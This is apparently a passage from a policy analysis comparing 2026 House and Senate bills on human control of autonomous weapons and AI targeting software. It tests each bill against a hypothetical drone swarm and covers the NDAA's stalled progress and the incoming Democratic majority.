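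The committee's text would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked both committees for a stronger rule, under which service members would make the final decision on using lethal autonomous weapons.

### The House bill and its five-year rule

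Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 17 July with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Pentagon would also have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because the bill says "or", an officer who only watched a screen could satisfy the requirement by providing oversight.

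The five-year rule, which would run from enactment, is more demanding. It would require a commander or operator to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described this as a check against a non-AI source, but the rule's wording is looser. A satellite photograph that AI software had already labeled might qualify, since AI did not generate all of it.

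A human source can also be wrong. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who attributed the strike on the Iranian school to old information in the Maven targeting system. The building had ceased to be part of a military compound by 2016, but nobody had updated the database. Checking the target against another old record kept by people would have satisfied the House rule without saving anyone. The sponsors could improve the rule by requiring the second source to be recent.

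Barrett had already offered a narrower amendment to the House NDAA in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would limit only "offensive" lethal force and let the Secretary waive the limit.

The table compares who decides under each bill, how the Pentagon could get around the main limit, and when Congress would find out.

| Sponsor | Who decides | Way around the main limit | When Congress hears |
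|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The Secretary, for waivers | One-year waiver, renewable | Within 5 days of a waiver |
| Gillibrand | Congress, for weapons outside the exceptions | None without a joint resolution | 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon |
| Schiff | Three senior officials at each of two stages | No emergency waiver | Every six months |
| Kelly | The testing director, before fielding | "When appropriate given system design" | Every six months, after a first report within a year |
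| Coons and Reed | The under secretary for research and engineering | 30 days' notice, if no defense committee objects | Yearly, and before an unmonitored weapon is exempt |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | The commander or operator, for each target | Missile defense exemption | One report within a year |

### What would happen to the swarm

Under the current directive, the hypothetical swarm of 40 drones hunting armored vehicles needs senior approval at two stages.

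Slotkin's bill might change nothing, because the Pentagon could argue that the commander exercised judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. But it would have more trouble showing "supervision" once jamming had cut the link, and might then need a waiver.

Gillibrand's proposal would bar use of the swarm until Congress authorized it by name. Schiff's would allow it with the usual approvals but require the drones to stop choosing targets when they lost contact. That rule would have saved 23 people in the bus case, because the drones misidentified the bus after the link failed. Schiff's wording also mentions "general classes" of targets, so a government lawyer could argue that choosing "armored vehicles" before launch was enough. The more natural reading is that an operator must have chosen the particular vehicle or group.

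Kelly's independent testers might have found that the model mistook covered windows for armor if they had tested for it. Under Coons and Reed's bill, personnel would have to monitor the drones consistently. The Secretary could exempt a swarm that lacked continuous monitoring if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days. A committee's objection may be unenforceable, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto an executive decision without passing a law.

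The House bill might ground the swarm for five years, although its sponsors don't call it a ban. A commander can't check a vehicle against a second source until the drone has found it. The swarm would break the rule with its first attack unless the link held and the drones waited for an answer.

### What would happen to software that only proposes targets

Slotkin's limit on lethal force covers only autonomous weapons, so an officer could keep accepting every recommendation from a targeting program in a command center. Schiff's bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets, but it exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. Both exemptions would probably cover Maven.

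The Coons-Reed bill is contradictory on whether targeting software such as Maven must be reviewed. It requires a review of every "artificial intelligence capability", which should include such software, but exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. Negotiators would need to settle which provision applies to Maven.

Gillibrand's approval and testing rules would matter most before deployment. The House rule would matter most when an officer is deciding whether to accept a recommendation, because it would require a second source. Kelly's proposal would apply afterward, by creating a central record of incidents modeled on aviation safety reporting. The Senate committee adopted this idea too. Kelly's version would require units to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. The Pentagon could then begin to learn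 how often its software is wrong and how often people catch the mistake.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Michael warned that American troops would suffer if the United States lost its technological lead, and that warning applies to any rule that slows the Pentagon down. Coons and Reed accept much of this argument. Their one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), says that failing to field AI rapidly could give China and Russia a decisive advantage, but that "speed must be matched with care". Their bill would require human oversight and a manual override only until AI systems reach a reliability threshold, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

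The objection is strongest against Gillibrand's bill. If a war began suddenly and American forces needed an offensive swarm, even a willing Congress might take weeks to approve it. She could add a short emergency waiver like Slotkin's without giving up the principle of congressional approval. The House sponsors would require the Pentagon to report how far their rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would provide at least some evidence.

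Most of the sponsors planned for missile defense. The House bill exempts all American missile defenses. Schiff exempts systems used only against incoming weapons when there is no time for a person to approve each shot and nobody is likely to be hurt. Gillibrand exempts the defense of a particular place or vessel and the interception of surface-to-air missiles, but Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptor may fit neither exception. If it selected its targets autonomously, Congress might have to approve it by name.

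Sponsors have responded differently to the argument that adversaries won't restrain themselves. Slotkin says the United States must win the AI race with China and needs limits to do so properly. Beyer argues in the Office of Representative Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. This moral argument doesn't depend on what China does. However, the text of his bill is weaker than his principle, since oversight alone can satisfy its permanent rule. Chinese misconduct is also a poor reason to skip testing, because unreliable drones would be no use against China.

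The hardest objection to answer is that the wording is vague. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) agrees that the House bill addresses the right question but argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". Schiff's bill comes closest to dealing with rushed approvals, but it provides only that testing "may" include whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Requiring these tests by changing "may" to "shall" would probably do more for human control than another definition of it.

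### The NDAA in December and the new majority

The NDAA is the only one of these measures with a realistic chance of becoming law before January. Slotkin saw the limits in the committee's starting draft as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language in that draft, so something other than human control of weapons has stalled the bill.

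The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA 44–12, but the full House refused to take it up on 30 June. The House agreed to consider it in July, by 214 votes to 211, under a rule that attached a separate bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The attached bill gave many Democrats a reason unrelated to weapons to oppose the NDAA. In the Senate, the motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

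Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Congress had still not passed a final defense authorization bill by 5 December, 65 days into the new fiscal year. Since fiscal 1977, the authorization has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year.

The negotiators may not keep the Senate's rules. The House version orders updates to Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. An order to update a policy is much easier to satisfy than a detailed statute, and Trump has already given Hegseth such an order.

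If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the NDAA and all the stand-alone bills expire. Democrats then take over both chambers, having won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats. They could write a new bill in committee without Republican votes. If they hold only those minimums, they would need at least five Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 12 Republican senators and 35 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

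Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the bill he wrote with Coons is the most likely starting point. Gillibrand's ban would still be unlikely to pass, because Reed's own policy is to maximize the use of autonomy. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House committee, has said that oversight of the Pentagon will be his Democrats' top priority, with more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. He could begin that in January without a new law, which would need Trump's signature. Lawmakers could also ask Hegseth under oath about a formal review, a question from Ernst that remains unanswered.

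Ernst is leaving the Senate, and a Democrat will take over her subcommittee. The new majority's first NDAA will be for fiscal 2028, and work on it will begin with a budget request due in early February. If this year's bill fails, the limits could easily take until late 2027 to become law, and the Pentagon would keep buying drones under whatever version of the directive Hegseth issued.
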